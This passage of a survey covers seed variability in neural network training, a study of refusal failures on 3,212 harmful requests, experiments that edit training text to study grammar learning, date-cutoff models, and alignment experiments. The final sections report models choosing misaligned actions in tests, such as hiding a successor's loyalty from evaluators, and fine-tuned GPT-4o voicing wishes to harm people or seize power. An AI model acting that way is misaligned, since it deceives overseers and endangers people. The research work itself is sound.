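Summers and Dinneen trained their classifier identically for the first 50 of its 500 passes, then introduced randomness, and still found nearly the full variability. This seems to conflict with the results above, but they kept the randomness going for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues perturbed training only once. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, and two networks in the same valley can still classify individual images differently.

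Pretrained networks are generally far more stable during fine-tuning than new networks are during training. Language models are a partial exception. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned one of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the longest-trained checkpoint was the least stable on two of five tasks. They saw signs of the same pattern in OLMo, the model family that includes Olmo 3, but don't know the cause.

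A data ablation probably still needs replicate runs even if a fixed seed and exact arithmetic make the removed document the only difference between the two training setups. Removing the document changes at least one batch, which is a much larger disturbance than changing one bit in one weight. If this happens early, the runs will probably diverge about as much as runs with different seeds. The difference between the models then combines the document's effect with chance variation from both runs, and only repetition can separate them.

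### A twin study of refusal

The experiments so far mostly concern the accuracy of small classifiers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of chance that affect whether an assistant refuses harmful requests, a trait that matters for safety.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. It includes 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text) with three pretraining seeds for each, which gave them 75 models with 1 billion weights each. They post-trained each model twice on the same examples, including refusals of harmful requests, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 assistants each answered every one of 3,212 harmful test requests 20 times, and another language model judged whether each answer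 was a refusal.

Each assistant has a profile of 3,212 failure rates, where a failure is any response other than a refusal. The team measured how the correlation between two assistants' profiles depends on what the assistants have in common.

| What the two assistants share | All 25 data recipes | One data recipe, studied in more detail |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 0.985 |
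| The same pretraining seed and data, but separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 | not applicable |

Sharing a pretrained model raises the correlation by 0.173 over sharing only the data, while sharing only the data raises it by just 0.032 over sharing neither. The three averages were in the same order in all 25 data recipes.

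Profiles are distinctive enough that Chang and colleagues could use them to identify which pretrained model an assistant was built on. They compared each assistant's profile with those of assistants built on the 75 pretrained models with the other post-training seed, and picked the most similar. They found the right pretrained model all 75 times, and 98 percent of the time with only 50 randomly chosen requests. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar pretrained model in only 24 of 50 cases.

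#### Correcting for noise in the answers

With only 20 answers per request, each failure rate is an estimate. Even two identical models would get slightly different profiles, so their correlation would be below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

They first measured how well each assistant agrees with itself. Let $h$ be the correlation between the profile from its odd-numbered answers and the profile from its even-numbered answers. Each half has only ten answers per request, so a standard formula converts $h$ into the reliability $\rho$ of the full set of 20. The raw correlation $r$ between assistants $a$ and $b$ is then divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

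$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In an early batch of twelve assistants, reliabilities were around 0.945. Correcting for reliability raised the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for pairs from the same pretrained model, and from 0.767 to 0.81 for pairs that shared only the data. Most of the gap between the two kinds of pair was there before the correction, which widened it only from 0.163 to about 0.17.

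The team could also check the method because it had post-trained each of the twelve models again from the same pretrained model with the same seed, changing only how the software divided part of the work among processors. The old and new versions had a raw correlation of 0.945 and a corrected correlation of 0.9999, which is what the correction should give for models that behave identically.

The correction removes random noise but not a judge's systematic errors. The judge often mislabeled refusals as failures. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53 percent, which fell to about 28 percent after a check against human labels. Assistants built on the same pretrained model write very similar answers, so the judge could make the same mistakes on them, which would make them look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four assistants by hand.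 Without noise correction, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The 95 percent interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

#### Repeating the birth

Chang and colleagues call two assistants from one pretrained model identical twins. But these assistants share all of pretraining, so they are more like two copies of one person made at the end of school than two babies with the same genes.

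The team pretrained one DataDecide model twice more with the original seed, so all three runs started from the same initial weights and used the same data in the same order. The two new runs could differ from each other only because of computing noise, and from the original also because of hardware and software. After post-training, assistants from the three runs correlated at 0.844, which is only about 18 percent of the way from the correlation for pairs that share just the data to that for pairs that share a pretrained model.

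In short tests, the weights of such runs already differed after the first update, by about 2.5 millionths of their overall size. By step 100 the difference had grown more than 7,000-fold, to about 2 percent. In the full reruns, the distance from the original model reached 86 percent of the usual distance between models with different seeds by step 2,500 of 69,369, and was 94 percent at the end.

Two further runs took the initialization from one DataDecide model and the data order from another. Pairs that shared only the initialization correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, while pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. This is unsurprising if sharing both adds so little. It also casts some doubt on grids that cross initializations with data orders, since part of the apparent effect of a particular combination may be computing noise.

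Even the small increase in correlation from sharing a seed may not be real. On harmless requests, runs with the same seed correlated less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851). The published intervals show how much the results would vary with other requests, but not with other pretraining runs, and only three runs used the repeated seed.

Computing noise had a large effect in pretraining but almost none in post-training, where repeating a seed gave the same behaviour. This agrees with the broad finding that networks become more stable as training goes on. Human twin studies cannot split the remainder $E$ this way, but here the researchers could measure the test error by asking the model again, and the chance effects of each stage by rerunning that stage.

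#### What the data recipe does explain

The data recipe affects how often an assistant fails overall but hardly affects which requests it fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variance in average failure rate to the data recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed. The data recipe's share is very uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 70 percent.

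The two findings are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the averages. If one assistant fails on three requests 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, and another fails 40, 50 and 60 percent of the time, their profiles correlate perfectly even though their averages are 20 and 50 percent. A data recipe can therefore change how often a model refuses overall, while chance still determines which requests it fails on most.

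Even the average is hard to measure with one model. A single assistant's failure rate, as judged automatically, typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe, and the recipes differ by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one assistant from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six assistants per recipe. Using three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, reduces the error to 1.99 points. Based on the variance shares above, post-training one pretrained model twice would reduce it only to about 3.1 points, because both assistants would share the random effects of the same pretraining run.

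All of these models come from one family and have at most 1 billion weights. For the data recipe studied in more detail, the gap between sharing a pretrained model and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures are no basis for predicting the gap in a model a hundred times larger. The gap stayed about the same when the team used different safety examples, but the post-training was otherwise the same throughout and included no reinforcement learning. The 25 data recipes also draw on only five source collections of general text. A recipe that differed more, for example by leaving out a whole subject, might well change which requests a model refuses.

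## Altering training text to study how language and knowledge are learned

The 25 data recipes in the twin study of refusal differed in many ways at once, so the study could not show which text gave a model which trait. Linguists ask more narrowly which sentences a learner must see to master a point of grammar. To find out, they keep the model fixed and edit its training text, which applies the idea of controlled rearing experiments on kittens to language models. Feng and colleagues note that this approach has a long history in cognitive science, with examples from the 1990s.

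Much of this work bears on an old dispute about whether children are born with linguistic knowledge. Noam Chomsky and others took it as a sign of such knowledge that people accept some kinds of sentence they may never have heard. If a language model, which starts from random weights, learns to accept the same kinds of sentence from about as many words as a child hears, then its training text contains enough evidence for at least one kind of learner.

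*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence for a linguistic form, which is sentences that contain it, from indirect evidence, which is other sentences from which a learner could infer that the form is acceptable. A researcher can delete the direct evidence from a corpus, train a model on the rest, and test whether it still learns the form.

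### Removing "a beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. Linguists call this construction the AANN, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether models could learn it from training text that contained no examples of it.

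Their corpus had 100 million tokens, and a search pattern found 2,448 AANNs in it, about 0.02 percent of all utterances. They deleted these and repeated other utterances so that every model saw the same number of tokens. Then they trained small models from scratch, with three seeds per condition and up to 20 passes through the text.

The test had 2,027 sentences with AANNs that human raters had found clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each AANN competed with four spoiled versions. One put the numeral before the adjective ("a five beautiful days"), and the others left out the article, the adjective or the numeral. Misra and Mahowald scored each version $C$ by

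$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding text})}{p_u(C)},$$

where $|C|$ is its length, $p_m$ is the model's probability for it, and $p_u$ is the probability based only on how common each word is in that model's training text. Dividing by $p_u$ matters because deleting sentences also changes how common their words are. A model got an item right only if the good version outscored all four spoiled ones.

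Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70 percent of the time, and models that had seen no detected AANNs were right 47 percent of the time. Even 47 percent is well above chance, since a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the good sentence first 20 percent of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, the probability of winning four independent coin flips, but the four comparisons are not independent because they all include the same good sentence. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0.

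The models may have learned from AANNs that the search missed, though it caught 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. To test whether a few missed phrases could matter, the researchers replaced all the AANNs in one version of the corpus, and only 300 in another, with a word order that English does not allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Replacing 300 made almost no difference. Models trained on the full set of impossible phrases scored 37 percent on those phrases, which was lower than other models scored on AANNs they had never seen. The same models scored about 43 percent on real AANNs.

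Three runs per condition are enough to detect the main result, a 23-point drop. By the earlier formula, they would detect it 80 percent of the time even if replicate runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. To detect the 4-point difference between 47 and 43 percent equally often, the standard deviation would have to be below about 1.8.

To find out what the models had learned from, Misra and Mahowald also deleted related constructions and measured how much the score of unseen AANNs fell.

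| Removed in addition to AANNs | Example | Number | Further fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words before adjective, numeral and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a dozen" and the like before plural nouns | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
| These and other amounts treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
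| Random utterances | | 571,874 | Smaller than in the three rows above |

Phrases like "a few plums" apparently teach a model that "a" can introduce a plural amount. Removing the most closely related construction, as in "the usual forty dollars", from the training text had almost no effect, which the researchers had not predicted. Balancing adjectives and numerals also affected the models that only count four-word sequences, so that effect may reflect shallow statistics. The other deletions hardly affected those models.

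When the models did see AANNs, removing the related constructions mattered much less. Models that saw only the half of the AANNs with more varied words generally learned the construction better than models that saw only the more repetitive half.

### Finding the evidence without a guess

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Patil and colleagues (2024) had avoided this by testing only the effect of removing direct evidence. For each of fifteen points of grammar, they filtered the sentences that directly demonstrated it out of an English Wikipedia corpus and trained new models on the rest. Removing these sentences mostly had modest effects, so the remaining text must have contained indirect evidence, but the experiment could not show what that evidence was.

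Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it sentence by sentence. Retraining a model without each of 2.4 million sentences in turn would be hopeless, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result from a single trained model:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $f$ measures how badly the model does on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $\hat\theta$ is the model's trained weights, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the weights it would have if trained without sentence $i$. $N$ is the number of sentences, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on sentence $i$, $q$ is the gradient of $f$, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Roughly, a sentence ranks high if learning to predict it also moves the weights in a direction that improves the model's grammar.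 The ranking is approximate because the formula is exact only under conditions that neural networks do not meet, and $H$ is too large to invert.

The team therefore checked the ranking by retraining. For each point of grammar and each of five models with about 67 million weights, they set aside the direct evidence and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences, about 2.5 percent of the text. They then trained a new model from the same initialization with the same data order. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

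Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 comparisons. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the evidence for one point mainly affected that point, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 on other points.

Reusing a seed probably does little to keep the retrained models similar, because runs diverge so easily. But the random deletions disturb training just as much, so they show how much the results would change by chance alone. The size of the largest losses is less certain, because these tended to occur on points that the original models had barely learned. On one such point, the original models scored 31 percent.

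The influential sentences shared structure with the test sentences but little vocabulary. They met some of the conditions that define the direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. For the five points with enough direct evidence to compare, deleting 60,000 direct-evidence sentences did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence.

However, Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models generalized weakly from indirect evidence or failed to generalize for particular constructions.

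### Teaching a model which verbs have no passive

Children also have to learn that some verbs cannot be made passive. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". A child cannot learn this by rejecting every passive they have not heard, because English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which most adults have probably never heard.

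Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested two explanations of how learners know that some verbs resist the passive. Learners may notice that a verb is common in the active but hardly ever appears in the passive, or they may attend to meaning, because the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes a change. The two go together in ordinary English, so observation alone cannot separate them.

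The models had 117 million weights and were trained on 100 million words of web text, with five seeds for each version of the corpus. Models trained on the original text gave judgments of 28 verbs that correlated at 0.91 with those of English speakers. The correlation was only 0.42 on an older, noisier set of human ratings covering 475 verbs.

Leong and Linzen tested the effect of frequency by making ordinary verbs as rare in the passive as the exceptional ones. For example, they cut the passives of "drop" from 1,146 to 18 to match the ratio of actives to passives for "last". In all twelve pairings of an ordinary verb with an exceptional one, the ordinary verb's passive became less acceptable to the models, while their judgments of other verbs did not change significantly. But in eleven of the pairings, the ordinary verb was still more acceptable in the passive than the exceptional one, so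 frequency is only part of the explanation.

To test the effect of meaning, they put exceptional verbs into active sentences written for ordinary verbs, such as one in which a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. As predicted, this made the passives of "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable, but it had no consistent effect on the passive of "last".

In a final experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb appeared, the less the models accepted its passive. Meaning had a barely significant effect (p = 0.049), with models accepting the passive less if the verb had appeared in sentences about strong effects, such as robbing or frightening someone. Leong and Linzen count this as support for the explanation based on meaning, but it contradicts their stated prediction and so counts against that explanation.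 It may be weak evidence either way, because they tested the two groups of models on different sentences. Overall, the evidence is solid for frequency but mixed for meaning.

### Speech to children as training text

In controlled rearing, researchers can also replace the whole corpus. Children learn a language from far fewer words than language models usually need, possibly because adults speak to them in a way that is especially easy to learn from. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation with the collections of about 29 million words described earlier.

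Models trained on speech to children scored 78.3 percent on the grammar test, about the same as models trained on Wikipedia. Models trained on film and television subtitles scored 81.0 percent, and those trained on a mixture of sources scored 82.9 percent. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.0 points. On a test of word meaning, the models trained on speech to children scored lowest.

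The order of the conversations made little difference either. Presenting them from the youngest children to the oldest gave 75.6 percent, the reverse order 77.6 percent, and a random order 76.9 percent. With three seeds and standard deviations of about 1.2 points, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a point or two, but it found no evidence that starting with simple speech helps.

Feng and colleagues conclude that children probably owe their efficiency to how they learn rather than to better data. This is plausible, but the results also depend on which model is trained. Speech to children and dialogues written by GPT-4 had given similar results with the first kind of model, but with the BERT-like RoBERTa, the speech gave 58.4 percent and the dialogues gave 78.5 percent.

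Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, tested the claim that speech to children lets a learner work out what verbs mean without relying on grammar. They trained models with five seeds on 10-million-token corpora of speech to children, adult conversation, Wikipedia and other written English. They also altered each corpus in two ways. One version shuffled the words within every sentence, which destroys most of the grammar. The other kept the word order but replaced nouns, adjectives and adverbs with others of similar frequency. They then tested whether the models scored a sentence higher with its original verb than with a substitute.

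Shuffling did more harm than replacing words in all four corpora. For speech to children, it lowered accuracy by 13.0 points from 92.9 percent. The loss was 3.2 points larger for general written English and 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia, but not significantly different for adult conversation. So shuffling seems to do less harm to conversation in general, not only to speech to children. Sentence length may explain part of the difference, because sentences in the written corpora averaged about 20 words, and shuffling disrupts a long sentence more than a short one.

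### What a model can show about a child

The amount of text is the easiest difference to reduce between these models and children. Leong and Linzen cite estimates that English-speaking children hear between 26 and 91 million words by the age of 13, so a corpus of 100 million words is roughly comparable. Even so, Misra and Mahowald's models could go through their corpus 20 times, whereas a child hears each conversation once.

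Other differences are harder to remove. A child can watch a cup break, while a model has to infer from text alone which events change the things involved. Children also want to be understood, and adults often repeat their faulty sentences in corrected form. Transformers, the type of network used in these studies, have nothing like human limits on working memory.

Models may also find different things easy to learn than people do. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, expressed the same English content in 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained three models on each. For basic word order and the marking of subjects and objects, the models best learned combinations common in human languages. With more complex constructions, they also learned some combinations that are rare or unknown in human languages. This suggests that human languages also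 reflect pressures, perhaps from communication, that the models did not face.

These differences matter less if the question is what a learner could learn from the text. If someone argues that a grammatical rule must be inborn because children hear no evidence for it, a model that learns the rule from a similar amount of text is a counterexample, though it does not show that children learn the rule the same way. A model's failure to learn the rule would prove even less, since a child might succeed by means that the model lacks. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) similarly argues that carefully controlled training can constrain theories of language acquisition, though he calls the evidence so far tentative.

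Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, propose using language models much as biologists use laboratory animals, as an inexpensive way to find ideas worth testing on people. They studied verbs like "give", which allows both "gave a treat to Luna" and "gave Luna a treat". After checking that their models reproduced known results with children, they taught the models each invented verb in a single sentence using one of these constructions, then measured how readily the models accepted the verb in the other.

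This led to two predictions. First, children should extend a new verb differently depending on whether its first example puts the more prominent participant (one named by a pronoun, say) before the less prominent one. Second, the participant directly after the verb should matter more than the other. Misra and Kim designed experiments to test these predictions on children, but until those are run, the evidence comes only from models.

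### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can remove facts, as well as grammatical constructions, from the training text. Historians and forecasters would like to know what a well-informed person could have predicted at some moment in the past, but people today can't forget what happened next. For example, anyone asked to estimate Napoleon's chances at Waterloo knows that he lost, and the word "Waterloo" has even come to mean a decisive defeat.

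One proposal is to train a model on all surviving text from before a battle that France lost. A researcher could then give one copy invented newspaper reports of a French victory and compare its forecasts for Europe with those of a copy given reports of the actual defeat. Other copies could receive the same evidence in different orders, to measure whether the order biases their conclusions. Researchers could also estimate how much a scientist contributed by leaving that person's work out of the training text and checking whether the model reaches the scientist's result anyway.

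Critics of the idea doubt that anyone can fully exclude later knowledge. If a modern model writes the invented reports, it will have learned from its training data how the battle ended. True accounts also fit together in many small ways that invented ones do not, and a capable model might detect the difference.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, has proposed a scientific version of the test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Leakage could easily ruin this test, because a single later textbook in the corpus might contain the theory.

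Telling an ordinary model to ignore information from after a given date isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reviews studies in which models recalled economic figures even when researchers told them to use only information from before an earlier date. It also notes that a model's knowledge often ends at a different date from the one its developer reports.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds a set of Polish models limited to text from before 1918, and lists most of the other projects described below. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of these models.

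| Models | Weights | Training text ends | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Size of the smallest GPT-2 | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | Not listed |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Before 1913 | 54 billion |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 260 billion |

The recent cutoffs are mostly used for economic forecasting, where a model that has already read about a market crash will seem very good at predicting it. The older ones come closer to Hassabis's test, but TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are about a hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If such a model failed to come up with general relativity, too little training text would be an obvious explanation.

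Leaks are common. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the words "Digitized by Google", which scanning had left in the corpus. It also reports that a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, the same figures as talkie's, produces information from after its cutoff.

Knowledge from after the cutoff can also enter a model during post-training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out that a model is free of later knowledge only if both its pretraining text and its example conversations predate the cutoff. According to *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's model page, the developers took talkie's example conversations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they trained it further with another language model as judge, and a modern judge could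 pass on modern preferences.

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, using the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as saying that surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect if the cutoff kept most later text out of the training data. It is less clear why the increase was steepest two decades or more after the cutoff. The model may partly predict events of the 1930s and 1940s, some later text may have leaked in, or the vocabulary of the news may have changed more after the war.

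The developers also trained a model on modern text, using the same architecture and amount of computing. Comparing the two should help show what a model gets from the modern world. But old and modern text differ in style, subject matter and scanning errors as well as in what the writers knew. With only one model of each kind, a small difference between them could also be due to chance.

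## Changing training data to see what shapes alignment

Training text also describes AI systems. Novels, films and research papers often portray them as deceiving their makers or seizing power. Some researchers worry that a language model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way once developers turn it into an assistant. If they are right, text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users would reject, would help make models misaligned.

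To test whether training text about AI affects a model's alignment, researchers can edit that text and keep the rest of the training the same, as linguists have done with rare constructions and passive verbs. Comparing existing models can't answer the question, because they differ in far more than their training text about AI.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, more carefully chosen documents in a stage called midtraining. The first model's text was unchanged. For the second, a filter removed most documents about AI. The third and fourth had the unchanged text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned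 action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth's.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time.

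Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources about AI safety. For each one, other language models wrote thousands of the invented documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the training text.

On the article questions, the model trained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent with text about AI filtered out, 51 percent with added documents about misaligned AI, and 9 percent with added documents about aligned AI. On the held-out textbook questions, the rates were 40, 22, 40 and 6 percent, in the same order. The aligned documents had a large effect on both sets, while the misaligned ones had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook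 questions.

The filter changed more than the amount of text about AI. It removed any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". These documents made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and included many articles on software, biology and military matters. The team replaced them by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The lower rate of misaligned choices could come from removing stories about AI, or from removing much of the other technical text.

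The kind of document mattered as well. In a side experiment, the team rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the documents written around the test situations. Tice and colleagues suggest that those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. If so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that training on positive fiction about AI will make models behave better.

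### What survived post-training

The team then gave all the models the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions that received the invented documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra stage after it. The extra stage used 1 billion tokens, split evenly between invented documents and ordinary text. The late versions received about a tenth as many invented documents as the models that had them throughout training.

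| Change to the text about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Article questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
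| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned AI added after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

Before post-training, documents that came later in training had a larger effect, whether they made the model more aligned or less. After post-training, all the models trained on aligned documents still did better than the model trained on unchanged data, although their own rates of misaligned behavior had risen. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly concern harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI.

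The strangest result came from the model given misaligned documents throughout. It started out worse than the unchanged model and ended up clearly better, at 27 percent against 35. Tice and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. But the models given misaligned documents late had also seen plenty of bad behaviour, and they ended up worse than the unchanged model. Either the timing reverses the effect, or something peculiar happened in one of these runs. The rate for the model given misaligned documents throughout had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while it was still receiving them, and the team found no obvious error in the setup to explain this.

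### Error bars over eight prompts

Each of these percentages has a standard error of about 2 points or less. Tice and colleagues calculated it by asking each model every question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the two answers, and measuring how much the rate varied between formats. The error bars measure how much the result depends on the prompt's format, not how much it would change if the team trained the same model again.

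The team trained each model once. They say they lacked the resources for multiple seeds, and their appendices on further models, training details and filtering report no repeated runs either. They instead cite van der Wal and colleagues' finding that pretraining is fairly stable across seeds. But that finding mainly concerns accuracy and learning curves, and replicate runs have varied much more in their individual answers and in traits such as stereotyping.

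Chang and colleagues' study of refusal gives a rough idea of how large a difference chance alone could produce. An assistant in that study typically scored 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe, so the difference between two assistants would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points by chance alone. If the same held here, chance could not plausibly produce the 36-point effect of the aligned documents, and it would produce a gap as large as the filter's 14 points less than 1 percent of the time. But it would produce a gap of at least 6 points, the effect of the misaligned documents, about one time in five. The model trained on the misaligned documents improved by 8 points after post-training, and chance would produce a change that large about one time in ten. The improvement was 14 points when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The 3.44 figure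 comes from smaller models and a different trait, so these odds are only a guide.

The unchanged model was also pretrained in an earlier project, and the models with documents added throughout saw their data in a different order. The unchanged model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Because the team asked every question with the answer options in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. Part of the unchanged model's 45 percent may therefore come from choosing by position, which would exaggerate the gap between it and the filtered model.

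General ability varied too. After post-training, the unchanged model scored 66 percent on a test of physical common sense, while the model trained with aligned documents throughout scored 55 percent. A model trained on filtered text with the same kind of documents added also scored 66 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that differences in data order may be one cause of such fluctuations, but say that pretraining was too expensive for them to measure the effect.

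### When later examples contradict earlier documents

Late-stage documents would be most useful to developers if their effect survived later training. In one check, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished assistants on another 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices hardly changed, though the extra data was unrelated to the trait.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion weights on documents about an invented trading world, where a dispatcher decides which of five ships to send out. One set of documents describes dispatchers who maximize profit, and another describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. Each model trained on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets, then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to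 the same choice.

Those examples fit either motive equally well by design. The earlier documents determined which motive a model adopted, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with two grammatical rules that fitted the same sentences, the rule a model adopted depended on chance. When the two motives called for different ships, the model trained on the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit chose profit 92 percent of the time.

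The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 percent of the time. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change. The same sensitivity appeared in three models and across a wide range of document quantities, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

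Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never demonstrate. Five of the charter's rules appeared in the fine-tuning examples, and two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the models, followed those two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a control model whose documents had nothing to do with the charter. For a model with 27 billion weights, the difference was smaller, at 37 percent compared with 26. Documents can evidently influence which of two motives a model learns when the examples fit both equally well, but in these experiments a small number of clear examples had more influence than the documents.

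### Emergent misalignment and its control

Fine-tuning a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining does, so researchers can repeat it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for instance, repeats its fine-tuning experiments with three seeds and reports the averages. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the model developed a trait that the researchers had not meant to train.

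In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

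The control was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on secure code. Any fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's earlier safety training, and training only on code might make its answers strange. These risks applied to both copies, but only the one trained on insecure code became misaligned, which suggests that the code's insecurity was the cause.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and then extended it to other models. They note that the original headline rate of about 20 percent misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. In the new experiment, the copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for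 the control. The effect was largest on questions about what the model wished for or what it would do as ruler of the world, and almost absent when a user complained about her husband.

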